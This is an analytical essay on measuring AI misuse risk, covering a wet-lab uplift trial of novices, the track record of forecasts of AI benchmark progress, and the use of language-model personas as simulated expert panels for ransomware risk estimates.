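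The forecasters may be making that assumption. After they learned the trial result, their median forecast for the model group in a 2026 repeat was 7%, rising to 11% by 2030. Half of them gave a 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%, a remarkably narrow range given that chance alone would typically move the result of a 77-person group by about three points. The agreement may reflect anchoring, since they had seen both the result and one another's forecasts. They answered before the reanalysis appeared.

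Still, poor advice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because even professional scientists seem to get less from AI at the bench than at a desk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test based on 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. A better test of this kind should narrow the inference gap, but it would still measure how well a model reads a result and not what a novice does next.

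### Whether novices are the right people to test

Companies and researchers test novices because there are many of them and a model that could make them competent virologists would greatly increase the number of possible attackers. But people with some training may be the greater concern. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field might use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists in the field itself would mostly gain speed.

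If AI raised the success rate of 1,000 novices at some task from 5% to 7%, it would add 20 successes, the same number as if it raised the rate among 100 trained people from 30% to 50%. A trial of novices would show almost no effect in the first case and would not measure the second. Hong and colleagues checked whether prior experience changed the effect of AI and found no sign that it did, but they could check this only for the task of growing cells, and nearly everyone in the trial was a beginner.

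The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that make its result hard to apply to one. Participants worked alone, could not study between sessions and had to stop after eight weeks, whereas a determined group could divide the work and keep going. But the organisers also made the trial easier by supplying a working laboratory and all the materials, simplifying some tasks and never asking anyone to join the steps into a complete project. The models had no safety classifiers, though these might have made less difference than companies hope. In the computer-based study, about 90% of participants with AI gave no indication of having trouble with the models' safeguards.

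In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the people behind the trial argues that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real effect. Many participants were slow to learn to use the models. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, which the models could have checked for problems. Yet people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more practice with chatbots might not have helped much.

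The post recommends a large trial about every six months to check the cheaper written tests that companies run on each new model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating the VCT, and companies released four leading models while it ran. The main obstacle, according to the post, is finding people who can run such a study. Trials of experts would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and research that could itself be misused needs closer oversight.

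People with some training would be an easier next step, and Active Site has suggested testing groups such as doctoral students. A higher baseline success rate would also make the trial more informative. If 30% of trained participants succeeded without AI, about 90 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. A repeat with the same number of novices, at the 2025 baseline, would probably miss a doubling of the success rate.

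## How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Since 2022, several groups have published forecasts of AI progress that are precise enough to check, and most of those checked so far underestimated AI's test scores. A fair number of forecasters expected AI to take until the 2030s to match the best virologists.

A forecast can be wrong in more than one way. Suppose an expert predicts that the best model will solve 62% of a set of hacking puzzles by the end of the year, with a 90% interval of 50% to 74%, and the result is 82%. Her median was 20 points too low, and her interval was too narrow to include the result. A colleague with the same median but an interval of 35% to 90% would have allowed for it. Even someone who predicted exactly 82% could still be badly wrong about how many more break-ins would follow.

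### How far the forecasts fell short

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to change one another's minds. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These are the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that occurred:

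| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them the more accurate group on AI but the less accurate one on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

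The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend. The formula had an advantage because many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The tie therefore doesn't show that extending the trend would have predicted the AI results.

A younger and more enthusiastic group did better on AI. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. These were the median forecasts:

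| Question | Value when asked | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
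| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The second figures for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath are from OpenAI's o3 model, whose results came out around the time of the survey. Epoch AI calls the benchmark forecasts mostly right, which is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. But the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, and the OSWorld forecast was nearly 13 points too low after a later correction raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

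The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, will eventually be a much larger record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly surveys. For most quantities, each person gives 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and can explain them in writing.

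Few of LEAP's questions have reached their closing dates, but AI progress has already exceeded some of the forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* by Todd (2026), a member of the LEAP panel, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The table combines Todd's figures with the institute's own reports. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

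| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |
| AI solves, or greatly helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics | 60% chance by 2040 | AI apparently solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

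On the Millennium Prize question, the median expert gave a 20% chance of success by 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Researchers surveyed in December 2024, more than 1,000 of whom had published at leading AI conferences, were further off, with a median estimate of about 2054 for such a result. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

By Todd's count, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

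### Why the medians were too low

Some forecasters started from old numbers. The AI Digest survey's revenue figure of $4.7 billion was based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. LEAP's organisers gave a baseline of 1.5 hours for METR's time horizon when they opened their survey on April 20, 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published the 3.1-hour result, for Anthropic's Mythos model, three days before the survey closed. Most of the growth experts expected by December had therefore already happened.

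Others made little use of the trend. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations for the Cybench forecasts and found that some respondents mainly stressed how hard the puzzles were. Some respondents misjudged companies more than AI, because they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would suggest dangerous hacking ability and attract scrutiny.

Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often chose a figure halfway between the old rate and the new one. He had also thought in percentage points, whereas he now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equal in size to one from 10% to 20%. Odds are a better scale for scores in the middle or near the top of the range. The starting score on Cybench was 35%, which gives odds of about 0.54 (35 to 65). The median forecast of 62% implied that the odds would triple, but the actual score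 was 82%, a more than eightfold rise in the odds.

Forecasters who expect fast growth can also overshoot. For SWE-bench Verified, some respondents argued that scores climb quickly once they start to rise and that companies train their models specifically for this test. Epoch AI agrees with both arguments but can't fully explain why scores stopped at 81%.

Scores on small tests are noisy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2's score of 33% looks like five years of expected progress in a few weeks. A reader commented on the post that the model had solved five of the 15 problems in the set, and that earlier models had together solved three. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap between forecast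 and result, because Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025.

### Intervals that were too narrow

A median that is too low does less damage if the expert's interval still includes the actual result. *AI forecasting two years in* compares forecasts of the MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The tournament's AI experts had medians similar to those of the article's author. The author's forecasts were well calibrated, but the experts were probably overconfident about extreme results. A decision maker who looked only at the medians would have missed this difference.

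The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was also well calibrated on those two tests, but its intervals were much too narrow on a different set of AI questions. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that only two of 16 numerical answers fell between the crowd's 25% and 75% quantiles, when about eight should have. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would do this badly about one time in 500. Both answers that fell inside the range were counts of papers published on a topic, which are easier to extrapolate than most things in AI.

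Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers gave 90% intervals for when AI would reach various milestones. By 2023, only one interval had been wrong, because the researchers had expected AI to beat people at the video game Angry Birds by then. The article rates the forecasts less highly in light of a second survey of researchers in 2022.

LEAP's quantiles show how much of the panel's uncertainty its individual members acknowledge. If an analyst combines the experts' distributions by linear pooling, the spread of the result has two parts:

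total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variance to uncertainty within experts and 51% to disagreement between them. Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so a typical expert's is about √0.49, or 70%, of the pool's. She would have to widen her intervals by roughly 40% to reflect the panel's full range of views. She isn't necessarily overconfident, since she might know more than the others, but that can't be true of most of the panel.

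Anyone can test their own intervals with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini's quiz *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), which has about 30 questions. Half the questions ask for the probability of an event, and half ask for a range that the reader is 90% sure will contain the answer. Carlini promised to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to show them how their predictions were doing. His reason was that people hold confident opinions about AI, forget what they used to believe and state their views too vaguely for anyone to refute.

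On 15 range questions, a well-calibrated reader should miss one or two, and would miss four or more only about one time in 18 if the questions were independent. But readers can skip questions, and someone who answers only the easy ones will look better calibrated than they are.

### How many separate mistakes there were

Independence is a poor assumption for AI forecasts. If the tournament's four AI results had been independent and the superforecasters' probabilities correct, the chance of all four happening would have been:

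0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003

That is about one in 32,000. The same calculation for the specialists gives one in 500, so if the four results were independent, they favour the specialists by a factor of 65. But better language models raise scores on many tests together. If the results were as closely linked as the forecasts allow, the chance of all four would have been 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the specialists, a factor of less than four. The specialists still did better, but perhaps only because they were less wrong about how much language models would improve.

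A standard formula shows how quickly correlated evidence loses value. If n errors have an average correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as informative as the average of this many independent errors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent benchmarks if their forecast errors had a correlation of 0.5, and about 1.2 if the correlation were 0.8. Epoch AI notes that scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one general capability. But respondents underestimated progress on Cybench and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters who judge the general pace correctly can therefore still be wrong about a single test, which matters to a developer whose threshold depends on one test.

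### Scores and effects in the world

In the AI Digest survey, the forecasts of effects outside the laboratory were wrong in both directions. Revenue was nearly twice its forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast. Outdated data explain part of the revenue error, but even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion. Respondents who correctly forecast how good the models would become still underestimated how much customers would pay for them.

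The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of its own models' risks. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. Answering 50% every time would have done slightly better by the usual squared-error score, though three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters.

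Epoch AI relies too heavily on OpenAI's biology rating when it concludes that respondents underestimated how much AI could help non-experts create biological threats. OpenAI has raised that rating as a precaution, so respondents were predicting how a company would act under uncertainty. In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with models from mid-2025 were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without them. GPT-5.2, which Epoch AI thinks met the standard for "high", came later and may have been more helpful, but the rating alone doesn't show whether it was. Respondents could have predicted the rating wrongly and still been roughly right about how much AI would help novices.

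Forecasts of the wider economy have held up better so far. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one. But LEAP's forecasters slightly underestimated one measure of everyday use. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they hold different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Better forecasts of AI's abilities therefore wouldn't remove most of the disagreement. In the cyber pilot, both groups likewise accepted what the model could solve but disagreed about what criminals would gain from it.

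LEAP's panelists seem to treat scores as only loose evidence of impact. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. After nine months in which AI had exceeded several of their forecasts, experts raised their average rating from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. It is too early to tell whether these small revisions reflect sensible caution or slowness to learn.

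The closest LEAP has come to asking what AI progress means for harm was in May and June 2026. Its organisers asked how much cybercrime Americans would report to the FBI if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and how much if it progressed rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median experts' answers:

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
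| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Reported losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion. At that rate they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, well above the experts' median forecast even for rapid progress. The experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but simple extrapolation did well in the 2022 tournament, so an analyst should ask what those reasons are.

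The 2026 total will be an early check on these forecasts but a weak test of what AI adds to losses, because the two figures for that year are only $6 billion apart and the total also depends on how many victims report their losses. The conditions are broad descriptions of the state of AI in 2030, so a developer can't use the answers to estimate how much harm to expect from a model with a particular score.

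### Who answered, and what they were asked

AI Digest recruited its respondents mostly through social media and its newsletter. Of the 73% who had worked on or studied AI, four in five had five years' experience or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

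The AI Digest respondents forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, predicted 32% for the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. A self-selected group of junior enthusiasts therefore did better on this question than a panel of prominent experts. The enthusiasts may have followed the field more closely, but people who always expect fast progress will also look skilled whenever progress is fast. The same respondents expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did.

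Forecasts of AI progress can look too low or too high depending on which questions are checked. In a forecasting tournament analysed in 2023 and described by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, was also too high on some measures and too low on others. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario predicted a best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the actual best was 74.5%. Todd points out that it also predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. *Hurtling through 2026*, one forecaster's check of their own predictions, finds AI well ahead of them in mathematics but roughly on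 schedule in video and in organising practical tasks.

Todd's comparison of groups is also skewed because forecasts that are too low can be proven wrong early. A forecast of 75% by 2030 is clearly too low as soon as AI scores 94%, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the closing date. Todd acknowledges that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Any count made before the closing dates will therefore exaggerate how often people expected too little. This probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because people also expected too little on the tournament's AI questions and most of the AI Digest benchmarks, which have closed.

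The ranking of company leaders is the least reliable part of his comparison, because they made public statements, often vague ones, while the panelists gave numerical answers to fixed questions. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of such statements, marks as false the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The results of such a collection depend on which claims the collector looks for, since there are many striking claims that failed and also early claims that came true.

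Poor wording can also make an answer impossible to interpret. LEAP's organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would choose each description in that year. Their report originally presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the expected share of the panel choosing a description is different from the probability that it comes true.

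Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid and 20% would choose it otherwise. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, she should answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. An answer of 23% would mean she gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and probably many others did too. The institute corrected its report, but nobody can tell what each respondent meant.

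### Whether accuracy on scores carries over to harm

Forecasters' accuracy had little connection with their views about danger or when human-level AI would arrive, so it gives little guidance on whose risk estimates to trust. The tournament's organisers compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The biology forecasters who best predicted the laboratory trial's results disagreed about the risk of an outbreak nearly as much as the other forecasters did.

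These results don't rule out a modest link between forecasting skill and risk estimates, because accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, but only 30% of the variation in accuracy scores reflects skill and the rest is luck. The observed correlation would then be about 0.3 × √0.3, or 0.16. With 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from zero. Even so, a specialist's success at predicting last year's benchmark scores is not a good reason for an analyst to give her extra weight on questions of harm.

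The two tasks also require different knowledge. Someone can predict a Cybench score by extrapolating from published scores and knowing which models companies will release. Judging what the score means for crime requires knowing why criminals' projects fail, how companies detect intruders and how attackers get paid.

This limits how far the poor record on scores applies to panels like the Cybench pilot, whose experts didn't have to predict which puzzles a model would solve. An expert who had expected AI to take until 2030 to solve the hardest puzzle could still have answered well. Her mistake would do more harm at an earlier stage, when a company or government decides which abilities to prepare for and how soon.

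## Language models in place of human experts

In SaferAI's ransomware study, each specialist gave 50 estimates per round, which covered only one of nine attack scenarios. The full set required thousands of estimates, so for the rest Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told it to answer as a series of invented cybersecurity experts.

Simulated panels are much faster and cheaper than human ones. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reran the ransomware study with five simulated experts. This took 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1, while a three-round Delphi with people typically takes three to four months. An analyst can also rerun a simulated panel whenever new evidence arrives or someone disputes an assumption, which few organisations could afford to do with people.

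### How Scalable Delphi works

The analyst writes a briefing that sets out the quantity to estimate, the assumptions and the evidence, such as a description of the hardest puzzle the criminals' AI can solve. The same language model receives this briefing five times, each time with instructions to answer as a different person. In the cyber studies, these personas are a network defense specialist, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona gives a best guess, a plausible range and written reasons without seeing the other answers.

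Another copy of the model then acts as mediator. It summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower figures, without naming anyone or recommending a value. Each persona reads the summary and keeps or revises its answer. The analyst takes the mean or median of the final answers, or pools them with equal weights if the personas gave quantiles.

Nobody knows the true values of the quantities in a risk model, so Lorenz and Fritz looked for ways the method could fail. They checked whether it predicts known benchmark results, whether its answers respond to evidence, and how close its answers are to those of human panels.

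### Predicting benchmark scores

Lorenz and Fritz tested the personas on published Cybench scores for 20 AI agents, which are models equipped with tools. They hid one agent's score, showed the personas the other 19 with short descriptions of the agents, and asked them to predict the missing score. They repeated this for every agent, and did much the same with two other cyber benchmarks. Predictions by GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the average of the remaining scores.

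Memory doesn't explain the accuracy of these predictions, because the models' average errors were 13 and 19 points when they had to recall Cybench scores with no other scores to go on. But the predictions came from a single round of answers with no mediator, so they are evidence about the models, not the Delphi procedure. Part of the high correlation on BountyBench comes from knowing that agents fix software flaws far more often than they find them. Within one type of task, the correlation was 0.71.

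The personas' ranges were much less reliable than their best guesses. The ranges contained the true score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals, but a risk model must include some measure of uncertainty, and these ranges would often be too narrow.

To test how the models responded to evidence, the researchers removed the names of the agents and the benchmark. The correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 software flaws. Guessing near the average produces a negative correlation here, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest. Restoring the agents' names brought back most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark alone hardly helped. One persona, for example, reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than two Claude models and stronger than o3-mini, and so estimated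 its score at about 30%. The models used the evidence mainly to judge which AI products were better than others.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ice-sheet study by Bamber and colleagues and added a few years of later observations to the briefing. Ice loss had barely exceeded its earlier trend, and GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. It makes sense that the estimates fell, but it is unclear whether so short a record should lower an estimate for the year 2300 by a fifth, as it did in the hotter scenario. Lorenz and Fritz make no claim about the size of the change.

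### Why good benchmark predictions say little about harm

GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were about equally good at predicting benchmark scores. These are their median answers, and the human experts', about ransomware groups whose AI can solve the hardest test task:

| | Baseline | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |

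Multiplying the medians gives about 8,400 attempts a year for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1, a 19-fold difference. At least one of the models must be badly wrong, and their benchmark predictions don't show which. Their written reasons don't help either, because both panels always mentioned limits such as policing and a saturated market but disagreed about how restrictive those limits are.

Benchmark scores are unsuitable as calibration questions here because predicting them takes different knowledge from estimating real-world harm. Someone predicting a missing Cybench score has 19 scores on the same test to compare it with, and can get close by placing the agent between others of similar ability. There are no comparable figures for estimating how many criminal groups a new AI would attract.

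Questions about crime, such as how many ransomware groups will publish stolen data next month, would be a better check. Fatigue limits a human panel to perhaps 15 or 20 calibration questions, but an analyst could ask a model several hundred, provided the answers became known only after the model's training data ended.

### Close to which humans?

In the Cybench malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human groups were 16.6 points apart. Lorenz and Fritz count this as agreement with experts, but GPT-5.1's estimates must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B's on average, and nobody has established which group was more accurate.

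Both models also gave much higher estimates (51% to 61%) than either human group (30% to 39%) for the puzzle that took the fastest team two hours. The human experts had noticed that this puzzle took a long time to solve for reasons other than technical difficulty. The models may have treated the solve time as a measure of technical difficulty.

A more serious problem appeared in a question about ransom payments, which could be read two ways. The briefing listed an average payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays. The human experts estimated the average among victims who pay, but with each model, four of the five personas started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing.

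In the invented panel of Anna, Ben and Chloe, discussion corrected Ben because the other two had understood the question. Here, discussion led the only Opus 4.1 persona that had started from $550,000, as the question intended, to cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because it was an outlier. Its counterpart on GPT-5.1 kept its answer and correctly guessed why the others were lower.

Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' recorded reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. Every persona's initial estimate was then within 6% of $550,000. Few human studies could repair a question so quickly. But the gap between the simulated and human answers had pointed to the problem, and SaferAI's other eight scenarios have no human answers for comparison.

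The personas shared an interpretation because they were the same model given different instructions. In the ransomware study, personas on the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after the mediator's summary. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after the summary. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the pilot's five specialists with five identical superforecasters, the estimates changed by only two or three points.

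Adding personas therefore does little to cancel errors. If the personas' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the formula for correlated evidence gives five personas the weight of about 1.1 independent experts, and fifty personas also come to about 1.1. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and from disagreement between models, because the final spread is too small. Using several models helps only with errors they don't share, and both models made the same error on the ransom question.

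### SaferAI's simulated experts

Murray and colleagues compared human experts' estimates with those of Sonnet 4.5, using five simulated personas and a single round because early trials suggested that a second round changed little. For the probability that each step of a ransomware attack succeeds, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of groups, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower.

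Underestimates compound in a risk model because it multiplies its factors. If the estimates for the number of groups and for attempts per group are both 70% too low, the total is 91% too low, even if every probability is right. In the full model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in harm was in places more than ten times the simulated estimate.

An analyst can't fix this by scaling up the simulated figures. Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than the human panel, while Opus 4.1, from the same company, gave almost six times as many groups as the humans did for the hardest task. The size and direction of the error seem to depend on the model, and an analyst can measure them only against existing human estimates, which may also be wrong.

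The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. They sometimes gave a harder test task a lower estimate than an easier one, as one expert in the pilot had done. The simulated experts may have been judging how relevant each task was to the attack. Murray and colleagues add that the human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have led them to give steadily rising estimates.

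In two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of 2025 would reduce harm. This result came partly from an argument that unreliable AI tools would slow skilled attackers down, and partly from ranges that were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. In the earlier example of damage per attack, the most likely value was $300,000, but a maximum of $2 million raised the mean to $550,000. A simulated expert who keeps the same most likely value but gives a range of $200,000 to $500,000 lowers the mean to about $317,000. This reduces estimated harm by 42%, even though the expert has not claimed that attacks will do less damage.

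The human experts' estimates of total harm became more skewed towards extreme losses as the AI became more capable, but the simulated experts' estimates did not. One cybersecurity specialist reviewed all the simulated estimates for implausible values, which should catch gross errors but probably not a plausible range that is too regular.

### AI forecasters against the best humans

By late 2026, AI systems had largely proved that they could forecast well on ordinary questions, which might justify more trust in simulated experts. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. These systems do much more than answer a prompt. The best one, from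 a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters with ten professionals, on a scale where 0 means equal accuracy and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The AI team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026 (95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, 99 questions). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, which is not significantly different from 0 (p = 0.935). These results don't prove that the teams are equal, since the spring interval allows a lead of several points for the professionals or a smaller one for the AI team. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

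The quality of the forecasters mattered more than how many there were. The combined forecast of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 in the summer, so including weaker forecasters made the combined forecast much worse.

The dispute over these claims began with Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), which relied partly on what company founders had said about their profits. One said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on a prediction market. Such stories are weak evidence because people whose AI lost money have less reason to talk about it.

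ForecastBench is better evidence, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that its human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts and update them. The institute that runs ForecastBench acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the forecasts' age becomes less reliable with time. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services. Good Judgment also cited a large lead for Metaculus's professional forecasters, but the spring and summer results no longer support that claim.

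Good Judgment's other objection matters more for risk estimates. Forecasters see the current market price for half of ForecastBench's questions, which come from prediction markets and similar sites. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly more accurate. The two that came closest were from Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices.

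Dominus also compared the benchmark's own basic models with and without the market price. They typically scored 51.5 without it, on a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 50, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. No market sets a price on how many criminals will use a new AI, so a simulated panel in a risk study is closer to a model forecasting without the price. A detailed briefing and search tools would help the panel, but a model's success at improving on a crowd's estimate is little evidence that it can forecast well without one.

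In 2025, de Neufville doubted that AI could compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with an AI forecasting company, and in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he considers AI close to them, but describes its recent tournament successes as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

### Questions nobody has scored

Risk models depend on conditional forecasts, such as the chance that criminals succeed if their AI can solve a given puzzle. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions but expect it to improve gradually. The institute is preparing a new test.

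Uplift is harder still because it is a causal claim. As in the virology survey, the condition may also change a panel's view of AI progress in general. Isolating the effect of one model requires holding everything else constant, which is impossible with real events. The institute is therefore experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and check causal forecasts against the result. It is not yet known whether skill at forecasting in the game carries over to forecasting crime.

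AI systems, like humans, have also tended to underestimate AI progress. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

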